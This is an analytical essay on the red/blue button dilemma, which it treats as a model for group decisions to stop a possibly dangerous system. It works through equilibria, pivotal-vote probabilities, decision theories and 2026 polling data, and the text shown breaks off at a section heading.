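# Moral intuitions about switching off a dangerous system at a cost to oneself

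## What is the dilemma, and what makes it a question about shutdown?

The button dilemma is a thought experiment about risk and trust in a large group. Everyone privately presses a red button or a blue one. If more than half press blue, everyone survives; otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. The dilemma spread across social media in the spring of 2026. Some people thought red was the obvious choice, others thought blue was, and neither group could make much sense of the other.

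A group faces a related problem when it has to stop a system that may be dangerous. Nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and it stops only if enough people act, each making a sacrifice or taking a risk. A choice to stop, withdraw or delay such a system is a *shutdown decision*. The buttons represent only part of this situation.

### The rules, worked with ten people

With ten people, blue needs more than five presses, so it needs six.

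| Blue presses | Who lives | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All ten | 0 |
| 3 | The seven who pressed red | 3 |
| 5 | The five who pressed red | 5 |
| 6 | All ten, including the four who pressed red | 0 |
| 10 | All ten | 0 |

Each blue press up to the fifth adds a death, and the sixth brings the number of deaths back to zero. *Sawtooth Problems* (2026), an online essay on the dilemma, calls the whole family "sawtooth" because a graph of the survivors slopes downward and then jumps to the top. In the essay's own model of twenty people, half die if there are ten blue presses, and nobody dies if there are eleven.

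The most famous wording covers "more than 50%" and "less than 50%" but not an exact tie, which the table counts as a failure for blue. This hardly matters among eight billion people, but if a group of ten splits evenly, it determines whether five of them live or die.

The *threshold* is the number or share of people who must act for the outcome to change. *Sawtooth Problems* allows thresholds other than half. If blue needs more than 80 per cent, nine of the ten must press it, and if only eight do, those eight die. If blue needs more than 1 per cent of a hundred people, two presses are enough, and the only person who can die is someone who presses blue alone. If blue needs more than 100 per cent, it can never win, and everyone who presses it dies.

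So a group can save everyone in two ways, which differ in how many mistakes they tolerate. If the group aims for all red, a single blue press causes a death. If it aims for a blue majority, four of the ten can press red without anyone dying. But if the attempt at a blue majority fails, more people die the closer it came to succeeding. *Sawtooth Problems* acknowledges a point in favor of each side, since extra red presses make a blue failure less deadly while extra blue presses make it less likely.

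### Where it came from

Know Your Meme (2026), a website that documents internet culture, lists a Reddit poll posted by the user Deadshot37 on 20 April 2023 among the earliest known examples of the dilemma. The poll had a red button, a blue button and a majority rule. Over 4,000 people voted, most of them for blue.

In August 2023 a version with pills spread on Twitter, recently renamed X, as a poll usually credited to the account lisatomic. If more than half took the blue pill, everyone lived. If half or fewer did, the blue-pill takers died and the red-pill takers lived. On the forum The Motte, one member posted the poll in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* under the title "Are you stupid or am I evil?", and a very long thread followed.

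People also kept discussing the button dilemma. A thread on the Straight Dope message board, *Red button or blue button dilemma*, had begun by December 2025. In its version, everyone in one country votes. The opening post also suggests a variant in which one representative chooses for each household.

On 24 April 2026 Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, put the question to his followers on X, in a version where everyone in the world votes. The YouTube star MrBeast posted almost the same text four days later, and blue won both polls. Soave (2026) reproduced MrBeast's post in *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, and called the result distressing. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a survey of American adults in the first days of May, used Urban's wording and also found blue ahead. By June the dilemma had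 reached professional ethics. Kreuder's *Pressing the Button* (2026) set out to examine the moral principles behind each choice without claiming that either was clearly right.

People disagree partly because they picture different voters. According to the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026), Urban clarified that toddlers vote too, each alone in a room with no help. Toddlers press whatever they like, so a unanimous red vote is unattainable and some people who press blue will need rescuing. *Sawtooth Problems* leaves children out and assumes that every voter is lucid, because including children changes the question. The change is large, since under the essay's assumptions everyone who presses blue has decided to.

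### The blender, the raft and the killing device

The writer Roko Mijic responded to the 2023 poll by restating the choice with a blender. Anyone who walks into the blender dies unless at least half of all people walk in, in which case it jams and everyone survives. People who stay out are safe regardless. Walking in corresponds to blue and staying out to red. The rules are the same as in the button dilemma, except that a tie now goes to blue.

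Few people want to walk into a blender. *Sawtooth Problems* is partly a confession that its writer confidently presses the blue button but stays out of the blender, and feels like a hypocrite for it.

Participants in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* traded stories of the same kind. In one, a plane crashes at sea, leaving every passenger floating in a life vest. Somebody suggests making a raft out of the vests. It will hold if more than half of the passengers join in, but if fewer do, those who gave up their vests drown. It's hard to see why anyone would agree. Another participant replied with a story about an army approaching a village. The soldiers will kill anyone who stands in their way and leave everybody else alone, but they'll call off the attack if enough villagers come out to resist. In this story, joining in looks brave. The participant added that it makes sense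 only for a villager who expects some neighbours to fight whatever the odds, cares enough about them to risk death, and thinks the defence will probably be large enough.

Another retelling makes red look bad. A mad scientist kidnaps a crowd and gives each captive two buttons. The "KILL" button adds one to a counter and prints a sticker for whoever presses it. The "PEACE" button does nothing. If the count reaches half the number of captives by the next day, the scientist murders everyone without a sticker. "KILL" corresponds to red and "PEACE" to blue, but a captive who wants to be safe now has to add to the count that triggers the murders.

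Take away the scientist and the stickers, and what remains is the device version. A machine starts only if enough people go to its switch, and then it kills those who stayed away. (The story of the scientist has a loophole, since one captive could press "KILL" many times. The device version counts people, not presses.)

Described like this, the dilemma concerns whether a dangerous machine runs. Its threshold for starting the machine is equivalent to a shutdown's threshold for stopping it. If the machine starts when at least *k* of *n* people go to the switch, it stays off when at most *k* − 1 go, which is the same as at least *n* − *k* + 1 staying away.

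If a machine needs five of ten people at the switch, six must stay away to keep it off. These are the six blue presses in the table above. The number who must stay away falls as the machine needs more people, from all ten when any one person can start it to just one when it needs all ten.

Some people conclude that the story shouldn't change the answer. They argue that everyone has to press one button or the other, so pressing "PEACE" is the same as not pressing "KILL", and a sensible person ignores the labels. Others reply that people respond to labels, and whether pressing blue is a rescue or a pointless death depends on how many others press it. Both observations are correct, because the rules determine what happens for each number of blue presses but not how many to expect.

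The counting also leaves out which outcome takes effort. In the device version, the machine starts in the off position and stays off if everybody stays at home, whereas in a real shutdown the system is usually already running and would keep running. The button dilemma has no starting position, because everyone must press a button. Some defenders of red add one, arguing that if each person had a switch already set to red, nobody would have a reason to be the first to move it.

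### Why "everyone red" is not the only equilibrium

Press accounts often bring in game theory to settle the matter for red. It does support red, though less decisively than they suggest.

Take one of the ten, Ana, and suppose for now that she cares only about her own survival. What she should do depends on how many of the other nine press blue:

- If four or fewer do, she lives by pressing red and dies by pressing blue.
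- If exactly five do, she lives either way, but her choice decides whether those five live. She is *pivotal*, meaning that her single choice determines whether the group reaches the threshold.
- If six or more do, everyone lives whatever she presses.

Red is never worse for Ana and is sometimes better, so game theorists would call it *weakly dominant*. Pirate Wires calls red "the dominant strategy", which is correct if "dominant" means weakly dominant and the player is selfish. The article notes an exception for someone who holds the deciding vote and whose mother chose blue.

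An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody would do better by changing only their own choice. All ten people pressing red is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to blue would die. If between one and five people press blue, each of them would die but could survive by switching to red, so none of those outcomes is an equilibrium. If six or more press blue, everyone survives and nobody can do better by switching, so every blue majority is also an equilibrium. Ten people can press two buttons in 1,024 different combinations, of which 386 are blue majorities and one is all red.

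Steven Conway, who teaches game studies at Swinburne University, writes in Open Forum's *Them or us?* (2026) that choosing red leads to "the Nash equilibrium", which he explains as the best choice for someone pursuing their own interests. That explanation fits a dominant option better than an equilibrium. He also writes "the" as if there were only one equilibrium, but every blue majority is one too. Soave more carefully grants that a unanimous blue vote also saves everybody, and bases his case on the danger of trying to reach that outcome.

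A sound argument supports the press version. If no player uses a weakly dominated option, all ten press red, and all-red is the only equilibrium left. For selfish players it is also a strict equilibrium, since a person who leaves it dies, while a person who leaves a blue majority loses nothing. The Motte member who started the 2023 thread probably meant this when he wrote that both unanimous outcomes were equilibria but only red was stable.

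All-red is an equilibrium because no one would gain by being the only person to switch to blue. Someone in the same thread objected that it can't be one, since a single person pressing blue is enough to spoil it. That misreads the definition, but the objection does point to a real weakness, because all-red leaves no room for error and real groups contain people who misread the question.

If the players care about one another, the equilibria stay the same but their stability changes. When exactly six players press blue, any one of them who switched to red would survive but kill the other five. A player who cares about the others has a strong reason not to switch, so this outcome is now stable in much the same way as everyone pressing red. Because there are several equilibria, a group's result depends on what its members expect of each other, and a story about a blender creates different expectations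 from a story about a button marked "KILL".

### From the buttons to a real shutdown

In 2015 Jeff Kaufman was on Boston's Red Line when his train pulled out of a station with a man shouting that the door had trapped his arm. Kaufman and others in the car yelled for someone to pull the emergency brake. Nobody did, and the train kept speeding up until Kaufman went to the back of the car and pulled it himself. In *Pulling the Lever in a Subway Problem*, Kaufman (2026) reviewed the decision. The worst he had feared was a serious and perhaps permanent injury to one arm. He compared that with an hour's delay for some 25,000 people, or about four years of waking life in total. He now thinks the arm probably wasn't stuck.

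The train case has all three features of a shutdown decision. The danger was unknown, because nobody could see exactly where the door had closed. Pulling the brake had a downside for the person who did it, who had to sit through the delay with everyone else. The threshold for stopping the train was the lowest possible, since one person was enough.

The button dilemma has the threshold and the cost to oneself, but its danger is known. Everyone is certain that blue pressers die if blue falls short, and they have to guess only what other people will do. Making the danger uncertain makes little difference. Suppose the device is lethal with some chance *d*. Someone who stays away in vain then dies with chance *d*, but the people whom a successful refusal protects faced only that same chance. The uncertainty reduces the risk and the benefit in the same proportion, so the better choice stays the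 same for anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability. Stopping a train is different because the delay is certain and the injury is only possible, so the choice depends heavily on how likely the injury is.

The button dilemma is also unusual in who is at risk. If nobody presses blue, nobody is in danger, so blue pressers rescue only other blue pressers. Critics of blue emphasize this point. Soave compares blue pressers to hikers who leave a safe jungle path for one with quicksand and then count on a crowd to pull them out. The comparison is a reasonable objection to pressing blue, but it would not work against Kaufman, because the man at the door was in trouble (or seemed to be) before anyone thought about the brake.

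What separates the two cases is the *harm rule*, the part of a dilemma that settles who suffers if too few people act.

| Who suffers if too few act | Everyday example | What happens to someone who holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Those who acted | Workers walk out over an unsafe machine; if too few join, the employer sacks the ones who did | Keeps the job either way |
| Everyone | Neighbours pile up sandbags before a flood; if the wall stays too low, every house floods | Saves the effort but shares the flood |
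| Outsiders | Passengers on Kaufman's train can pull the brake; if none does, the man at the door may lose the use of his arm | Unharmed, and arrives on time |

In the button, blender and device versions, the harm falls on those who acted, if "acting" includes keeping away from the device's switch. In economists' experiments on shared dangers, it usually falls on everyone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests AI agents on a game of this type. Each player starts with 40 units of money and, in each of ten rounds, pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the group pays in less than 120 units in total, there is a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance, depending on the version, that everyone loses their remaining money.

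Changing the harm rule can reverse what a selfish person should do. *Sawtooth Problems* includes a variant in which red pressers have only an even chance of survival when blue falls short. If Ana is again one of the ten and four or fewer of the others press blue, red still suits her better, because it gives her an even chance and blue gives her none. If exactly five do, blue makes her safe and red gives her only an even chance, so neither colour dominates any more. If a blue failure instead kills everybody, blue becomes weakly dominant, because it can save her and can't make anything worse. If a shutdown under this "everyone" rule is still hard, it must be because acting itself means giving something up, such as a day's work or a service that people rely on.

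The even-chance variant is easiest to follow with two people, where blue wins only if both press it. Ana does best by pressing the same button as her friend. This is an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others will and to hold back otherwise. It is also called the stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. Under the original rules, the two-person game is also an assurance game provided the friends care about each other, since Ana's blue press then saves a friend who pressed blue but does nothing for one who pressed red. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) arrives at such a game for two AI developers, on the assumption that a second dangerous project adds no risk to the first.

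In an assurance game, a believable promise can largely solve the problem. One variant of the pill poll, modelled on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, lets everyone who took the blue pill spit it out if too few others took it. Workers can similarly sign a pledge to walk out that takes effect only when enough of them have signed. This works for selfish people when the harm would fall on them too, but if it would fall only on outsiders, they have no reason to sign, however many others already have.

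## When does one person's choice do more good than harm?

If Ana, one of the ten people in the earlier example, cares about the other nine, red is no longer weakly dominant for her, because red is worse when her choice decides the outcome.

Discussions of the dilemma often skip the tie, in which the reader's own press decides the result. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, lays out the choice in a grid with one column for a blue failure and another for a blue victory. Red does at least as well as blue in both, but the grid has no column for a tie. Agarwal (2026) argues in *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for the AI company Softmax, that the case for red holds even for people who value others' lives above their own, and mentions the tie only in a footnote. For such people the tie is the main reason to press blue, so its likelihood matters.

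If each of the other nine is equally likely to press either button, independently of the rest, their choices have 512 equally likely outcomes. Exactly five of them press blue in 126 of these, so Ana is pivotal with probability 0.246. Her blue press saves five people when she is pivotal, or an average of 1.23 people across all outcomes. But in half of the 512 outcomes, four or fewer of the nine press blue, and then a blue press kills her.

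Whether 1.23 strangers' lives are worth a 50% chance of her own death depends on her *self-weight*, *w*, the number of strangers' lives she counts as equal to her own. By her own weighting, blue is better if 1.23 is greater than 0.5 × *w*, which is true when *w* is below about 2.5. An altruist who values her own life the same as a stranger's (*w* = 1) therefore presses blue, while an egoist, who gives strangers no weight, presses red.

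### Why the size of the population cancels out

The same calculation works for eight billion people, although the chance of being pivotal is then tiny. Let *n* be the number of other people and *t* the threshold as a share of them. Nobody knows what share will press blue, but a person can think some shares are more likely than others. Let *f* be the probability density of that belief and *F* its cumulative probability. *F*(*t*) is then the chance that blue falls short, and *f*(*t*) measures how much probability the person puts on shares very close to the threshold.

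1. One person more or less moves the blue share by 1/*n*, so the others land exactly one press short with a chance of about *f*(*t*)/*n*.
2. In that event a blue press saves everyone else who pressed blue, about *t* × *n* people.
3. Multiplying the two gives *t* × *f*(*t*) strangers saved on average. The *n* has gone.
4. A blue press is fatal with probability *F*(*t*), which counts as a loss of *w* × *F*(*t*).

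Blue is the better choice when *t·f*(*t*) is greater than *w·F*(*t*), which means when *w* is below the break-even self-weight of *t·f*(*t*)/*F*(*t*). Red is the better choice when *w* is above it.

Philosophers have described this cancellation in elections. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett (2020) considers a voter who gives everyone's interests equal weight. Voting is worthwhile if ½ × *B* × *d* exceeds the cost *c*, where *B* is the benefit to society of the better candidate and *d* is the chance of casting a decisive vote. The half is there because a decisive vote either makes or breaks a tie, and Barnett assumes a coin toss settles ties, so the vote changes the better candidate's chance of winning by half. As the electorate grows, *d* shrinks but *B* grows with the number of citizens. If *d* is at least one divided by that number, voting is worthwhile when the average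 citizen gains more than twice *c*.

The size of the total death toll should not affect whether someone presses blue. Suppose a person thinks that every blue share between 25 and 75 per cent is equally likely. Pressing blue then gives them a 50 per cent chance of death and lowers the expected number of deaths among others from 1,500,000,000 to 1,499,999,999. A popular argument for red is that this change is too small to justify the risk, but it is one whole life, as it would be in a town of a thousand. A person with a self-weight below 2 should accept the trade, and someone with a higher self-weight can coherently refuse it.

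### Four beliefs about the other voters

With the threshold at one half, the choice depends heavily on what a person expects others to choose. Under the first belief below, all blue shares are equally likely. The other three beliefs are normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 0.05, or five percentage points.

| Belief about the blue share | Chance that blue falls short | Strangers saved on average | Break-even self-weight |
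|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| Normal, mean 0.58 | 5.5% | 1.11 | About 20 |
| Normal, mean 0.45 | 84% | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Normal, mean 0.40 | 98% | 0.54 | 0.55 |

A reader's comment under *Sawtooth Problems* makes the first row easy to check. With 101 voters, each voter faces 50 possible results in which pressing red saves one life, their own, and one in which pressing blue saves 50. If all results are equally likely, the two choices are equally good for someone who counts every life the same.

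The mean of 0.58 is close to the result of Urban's poll on X. For someone with that belief, pressing blue carries little danger, and pressing red makes sense only if they would not give their own life for 20 strangers.

The third row is less intuitive, because an equal-weight altruist presses blue even though it will probably lose. Anyone who presses blue has an 84 per cent chance of dying without saving anyone. But the expected result is so near the threshold that a tie is relatively likely, and a blue press saves 2.42 strangers on average, against an expected loss of 0.84 of the presser's own life. The altruist switches to red only when the expected blue share drops to about 41.5 per cent, where blue has less than a one-in-twenty chance of winning. Someone with a self-weight of 3 would already press red at 45 per cent.

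Greater uncertainty can also strengthen the case for blue. If the last row's standard deviation is 0.10 instead of 0.05, its break-even self-weight rises from 0.55 to 1.4, because the wider distribution puts more probability near one half.

### What changes if the odds are known

Greater confidence has the opposite effect. At a mean of 0.45, cutting the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers the break-even self-weight from 2.9 to 0.44. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the break-even self-weight is 0.00007, so practically nobody should press blue.

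In the extreme case, a person is certain of the probability, *p*, that each stranger presses blue, and thinks that strangers choose independently. Among eight billion people, the share who press blue will then almost certainly be within 0.002 percentage points of *p*.

Participants in *To blue or not to blue?*, a thread on The Philosophy Forum, worked through this case. If each person is exactly 50 per cent likely to press red, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 100,000. With four billion lives depending on it, that is a powerful reason to press blue. But if each person is 50.1 per cent likely to press red, a tie is about 179 standard deviations from the expected result, and its probability has nearly 7,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first non-zero digit.

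Another participant in *To blue or not to blue?* wrote a short program to compare the buttons for smaller groups. With an even number of others, 2*X*, an equal-weight altruist should press blue if *X* times the chance of exactly *X* blue presses is at least the chance of fewer than *X*. This condition always holds when *p*, the chance that each other person presses blue, is one half or more. When *p* is lower, blue can still be right in a small group, but red becomes the better choice once the group is large enough. For a population the size of humanity, the rule is to vote with the expected majority. Agarwal reaches the same rule for people who know their population's habits. If that majority is blue, pressing blue has almost no benefit and almost no risk.

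The participant who made the case for red then calculated that blue is better only if *p* lies in a window about 5 in 100,000 wide, and concluded that red is better in almost every realistic situation. He had already withdrawn an earlier claim that red is better even when *p* is exactly one half. A reply in *To blue or not to blue?* pointed out that he had also wrongly counted red as saving the presser's life when blue wins and nobody needs saving. After that correction, blue is better for an equal-weight altruist at any *p* above about 49.997 per cent, though usually by a minute amount.

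Even if we accept his window, the conclusion doesn't follow for someone who is unsure of *p*. If they consider every value of *p* equally likely, the chance that it lies in the window is about 5 in 100,000. But inside the window, a blue press saves nearly 10,000 people on average. Multiplying the two gives half a life, the figure in the first row of the table. Nearly all the good that a blue press can do therefore comes from the window, so we can't ignore it just because it is narrow.

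Political philosophy has a well-known version of this mistake. Jason Brennan imagined a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion, in an election with about 122 million voters, each 50.5 per cent likely to support her. As Barnett recounts, the expected value of one more vote came to $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. *Casting the Decisive Vote*, an essay on the chance of changing an election, traces this absurdly small number to the assumption that the 50.5 per cent is known exactly, which effectively rules out a tie. Yet in 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had some 2.5 million voters, came down to one vote. For the American presidential election of 2008, statisticians used polls and past results to estimate that an average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive.

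People facing the buttons would have much less evidence than pollsters do before an election, because nobody has ever run the vote for real. The uncertain beliefs in the table are therefore a better model of their position than any fixed *p*.

### Does red win "under most priors"?

In a footnote on the tie, Agarwal grants that a pivotal blue press would save others, but says red is still better "under most priors" and the most obvious ways of valuing outcomes. A prior is the belief someone holds before seeing evidence. There is no natural way to count priors, so the claim needs some restriction before anyone can test it.

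*Casting the Decisive Vote* makes the reasonable assumption that the belief about vote shares has a single peak. On the side of the halfway mark without the peak, the density can only rise or stay level towards the middle. The probability on that side is at least *p*ᵤ, the underdog's chance of winning. Because that side covers half of all possible shares, its average density is at least 2*p*ᵤ, and the density at the centre is at least as high as that average. The chance of a decisive vote is therefore at least 2*p*ᵤ/*n*.

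In the button problem, a tie puts half the population's lives at stake, so this means that a blue press saves at least *p*ᵤ strangers on average. If blue is the favourite, *p*ᵤ is also the chance that a blue presser dies, because red is then the underdog. So blue is at least as good as red for an equal-weight altruist on every single-peaked belief that makes blue at least as likely as not to win. Agarwal's claim therefore fails for that person across a very large class of priors. It also fails for some priors in which blue is the clear underdog, as the third row of the table shows.

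The claim is stronger for people with high self-weights. A self-weight of 25 is enough to favour red in all four rows, and most people may well value their own life more than the lives of 25 strangers. The claim also holds for beliefs with two peaks. Someone who expects a landslide but cannot tell which way, with blue near either 20 or 80 per cent, has a 50 per cent chance of dying if they press blue and almost no chance of being pivotal. The essay on elections treats such beliefs as implausible before a vote. They are easier to defend for the buttons, where a whole population might follow the same cue. YouGov's result, 64 per cent for blue against 19 for red, supports expecting a blue majority, if survey answers indicate what people would do with their lives at stake.

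### Other thresholds, and a corrected mistake

*Sawtooth Problems*, published in May 2026, illustrates the formula with bar graphs showing the share of people who survive at each number of blue presses. At the threshold, the bars jump by *t*, the share whom a pivotal press would save. The formula multiplies *t* by the density of the belief at the threshold.

The essay redraws the graph for a hundred people with the threshold at 99 per cent. The jump is at the far right, and 99 blue presses leave one survivor. With the threshold at 1 per cent, the jump shrinks to a small notch on the left. At 100 per cent only the slope remains, and at zero the graph is a solid rectangle because everyone lives whatever they press. With two people the graph has three bars. If both choose at random, there is a 50 per cent chance of the middle outcome, in which one of them dies.

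Raising the threshold makes no difference on a uniform belief. A threshold of 99 per cent makes failure almost certain, but a pivotal press then saves 99 people, so the break-even self-weight is still exactly 1. The threshold matters because real expectations aren't uniform. The essay cites a poll with an 80 per cent threshold in which 66.5 per cent chose blue, a result that would have killed everyone who chose it. Someone who expected that share, give or take five points, should press blue only if they valued a stranger's life at about six times their own.

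The essay contained an arithmetic error about the variant in which red pressers have only an even chance of surviving if blue falls short. It first argued that a purely selfish person should switch to blue as soon as blue was more likely than not to win. Its writer retracted this in a footnote days after publication. The argument had compared red's 50 per cent with blue's chance of winning, but red pressers also survive if blue wins. If blue has an even chance of winning, a red presser survives 75 per cent of the time and a blue presser 50 per cent.

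The correction also applies when the odds aren't even. If blue wins with probability *q*, someone who presses blue survives with probability *q*, while someone who presses red survives with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which is higher unless blue is certain to win. Pressing blue improves a person's own chance of survival only if their press decides the outcome, and in a large group that is too unlikely to matter to a selfish person.

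### People who reason alike

Now suppose two of the other nine think about the dilemma exactly as Ana does, so all three will press the same button, while the remaining seven choose at random. If the three press blue, they save everyone when three, four or five of the seven also press blue, and they rescue 2.7 people on average. They die if two or fewer do, which has a 23 per cent chance of happening. If Ana counts her own life as *w* and the other two as one each, she should now favour blue up to a self-weight of about 10, compared with 2.5 when everyone chose independently.

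Theories of rational choice differ on whether Ana may count the other two presses along with her own. Under *causal decision theory*, she counts only what her act causes. Her press doesn't cause anyone else's, so her limit stays at 2.5 if, as before, she thinks each of the nine equally likely to press either button. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen, so she also counts whatever her choice is evidence of. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats a decision as the output of a procedure, so she counts the choices of everyone who runs the same procedure.

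In a large population, self-weight matters less when people's choices are linked. If *L* people, including the chooser, all press blue, they all die if blue fails, but they are about *L* times as likely as one person to make it succeed. As long as the group is a small part of the population, a chooser with self-weight *w* should act like someone whose self-weight is 1 + (*w* − 1)/*L*. A person who values their own life at a thousand strangers' and belongs to a linked group of 100,000 among eight billion people has an effective self-weight of 1.01. That person should press blue if the expected blue share is 45 per cent but red if it is 40 per cent, so linked choices do not always make blue right.

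The benefit of pressing blue can be much larger under evidential reasoning than under causal reasoning, where one blue press saves half a person on average. Someone who starts from a uniform belief might treat their own press as the first piece of evidence about humanity. After a blue press, the chance that blue falls short drops from 50 to 25 per cent; after a red one, it rises to 75. The expected share of humanity that dies is one twelfth in the first case and one sixth in the second, a difference of nearly 670 million people.

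Defenders of causal theory see this gap as proof of a mistake, because a press changes only what the presser believes about the voters' characters. The participant who defended red in *To blue or not to blue?* called choosing on that basis "optimizing for good news" and compared it to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave the second one behind. Evidential theorists would leave the thousand, while causal theorists would take both boxes because their contents are already fixed.

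The philosopher David Lewis had already charged in 1981 that evidential theory recommends managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about the theory but wrong to rest his case on Newcomb's problem, because functional theory gives the same answer there as evidential theory. The philosopher Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's account of functional theory is mistaken, and he explains why in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published referee report on a paper of theirs that a journal had rejected.

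A causal theorist can still count other people's presses when she actually influences them, as in a campaign before the vote. The same defender of red gave a formula for this, which needs no theory about what one press reveals. Suppose 480,000 of a million people will press blue, and a campaign would persuade another 30,000. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this is enough, the campaign saves 48,000 lives on average and loses 27,000. At 5 per cent, it saves 24,000 and loses 28,500. The campaign saves more lives than it loses if its chance of success is above about 6 per cent.

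The disagreement matters less in practice than the figure of 670 million would imply. That figure depends on treating oneself as a random sample of humanity, but someone who works through several decision theories before pressing a button is not typical. A small group of people who reason alike is more plausible, and its effect is modest, since it makes a self-centred chooser act more like an impartial one.

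### The sum for a shutdown

Economists have long described voting in similar terms. *Are They Willing to Participate?* (2025), a review of research on turnout, states the basic version: the value of voting is *P* × *B* − *C*, the chance of being decisive times the gain from winning, less the cost of taking part. A shutdown decision adds the possibility that the system was harmless all along. The rule for one person becomes:

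**Act if P(pivotal) × P(danger is real) × loss averted is greater than the cost of acting.**

Suppose ten people share a machine that stops if at least six of them act. There is a 10 per cent chance that the machine is dangerous, in which case each person loses 100 if it keeps running. If each of the other nine independently acts with probability one half, there is a 0.246 chance that exactly five of them act, so that the tenth person's choice decides whether the machine stops. To an egoist, acting is worth 0.246 × 0.1 × 100, or about 2.5. An altruist who weighs everyone equally counts all ten losses and should act even if it means losing up to about 25.

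Suppose each person who acts loses 10. Six people acting together could stop the machine, losing 60 in total but averting an expected loss of 100, so the group would gain. Six altruists would all act, but six egoists would all refuse because each would lose 10 for something worth 2.5 to them.

These amounts fall when a person thinks the others are either unlikely or very likely to act. The chance of being pivotal drops to 0.07 if each of the others acts with probability 0.3, because the attempt will probably fail anyway, and to 0.007 if each acts with probability 0.9, because the attempt will almost certainly succeed without help.

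Group size changes the value of acting for an egoist but not for an altruist. Suppose half of a thousand people must act, and 45 per cent are expected to, with the same five-point spread as before. Acting is then worth 48 to an equal-weight altruist and 0.05 to an egoist. With a million people, it is still worth 48 to the altruist but a thousand times less to the egoist. *Are They Willing to Participate?* notes the same difficulty in elections, where the simple formula implies that virtually nobody would vote.

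The harm rule determines how much loss a pivotal person averts. Here, that person saves the whole group, not just those who acted. If only outsiders were in danger, an egoist would count the loss averted as zero.

Multiplying the first two probabilities also assumes that they are independent. Often they aren't, because people are more likely to act against a machine that has given them reason to worry. Suppose the other nine each act with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. The overall chance of being pivotal is then only 0.025, and multiplying it by the 10 per cent chance that the danger is real undervalues the act almost tenfold. The correct figure to use is the chance of being pivotal *if* the danger is real, which is still 0.246.

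## What do people and AI models choose, and does the wording change it?

The best evidence on what people choose comes from the YouGov survey of early May 2026, which covered 1,112 American adult citizens. Among the randomly selected half who read Tim Urban's wording of the dilemma, 64 per cent chose blue, 19 per cent chose red and 17 per cent weren't sure. Blue would have won in this group even if everyone who was unsure had chosen red.

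The other half read the same rules with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red. Of these people, 62 per cent chose yellow and 24 per cent chose purple. With about 550 people in each half, the margin of error on each share is roughly 5.5 points, so the new colours made no clear difference to the overall result.

Other colours were worth trying because blue stands for the Democrats and red for the Republicans in American politics, and arguments about the buttons often sound like arguments between the parties. In the thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023*, one participant bet that people were confusing the buttons with the parties, and that this explained 99 per cent of the result. The yellow majority rules that out. But Democrats and Republicans did answer differently, and the gap was wider when the buttons had party colours.

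| Group | Blue | Red | Yellow | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64% | 19% | 62% | 24% |
| Democrats | 75% | 13% | 73% | 17% |
| Independents | 66% | 14% | 52% | 25% |
| Republicans | 49% | 32% | 63% | 29% |
| Men | 59% | 23% | 61% | 28% |
| Women | 68% | 16% | 63% | 20% |
| Under 30 | 59% | 21% | 56% | 31% |
| 65 and over | 68% | 15% | 70% | 16% |
| No degree | 58% | 19% | 61% | 24% |
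| College degree | 74% | 19% | 64% | 24% |

Democrats were 26 points more likely than Republicans to choose blue, but only 10 points more likely to choose yellow. Republicans were barely more likely to choose red than purple, but 18 per cent of them were unsure with the party colours, compared with 8 per cent without. Perhaps some Republicans hesitated to press a blue button but did not want to press a red one either. I would be cautious about this result, because each party group had only 150 to 200 people in each half, and independents moved just as far in the opposite direction for no obvious reason.

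Patterns that appear in both halves are more believable. In both, men chose the safe button more often than women, by seven or eight points, people under 30 chose it more often than people over 65, and graduates and non-graduates chose it equally often. Graduates appeared to favor blue more than non-graduates did because fewer of them were undecided, and this difference nearly disappears with yellow.

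YouGov surveys volunteers from its panel and weights their answers to match the population, so the survey is a fair guide to how American adults would answer. But the dilemma involves everyone in the world, and a sample of Americans can't show what the other 96 per cent of the world's people would press.

### Polls of followers and forums

Social media polls sample people who follow the account and choose to vote. Urban's poll gave blue 57.9 per cent, and Pirate Wires' *Which button would you press* (2026) describes MrBeast's result as nearly identical. The pill poll of August 2023 stood at 65 per cent for blue when the Motte thread began. These figures are close to YouGov's, which is some evidence that the blue majority isn't limited to one writer's fans. They can't show much more, because a large number of votes doesn't correct for self-selection.

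Other groups answer very differently. The person who opened the Motte thread also reported a poll on another site, where red won by 90 to 10, and dismissed most of the blue votes as coming from people who always pick the most dramatic option. If that poll was representative of the site, a member voting only with other members should press red, even if the same person should press blue when voting with YouGov's respondents. The share of blue votes to expect depends on who is voting, and a person's own online community is a poor guide to how eight billion people would vote.

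The polls also give mixed evidence on whether people pay attention to the threshold. Aella, a well-known poster on X, ran the poll with an 80 per cent threshold that *Sawtooth Problems* cites. Blue received 66.5 per cent of the vote, more than in Urban's poll, although the threshold was much higher. Different people answered the two polls, so the comparison doesn't prove that a higher threshold attracts blue votes, but it does suggest that many people choose blue because it seems the decent answer, without considering how likely it is to win. A much better test would be a survey that gave random halves of one sample different thresholds, as YouGov did with colours.

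### Would people do the same with their lives at stake?

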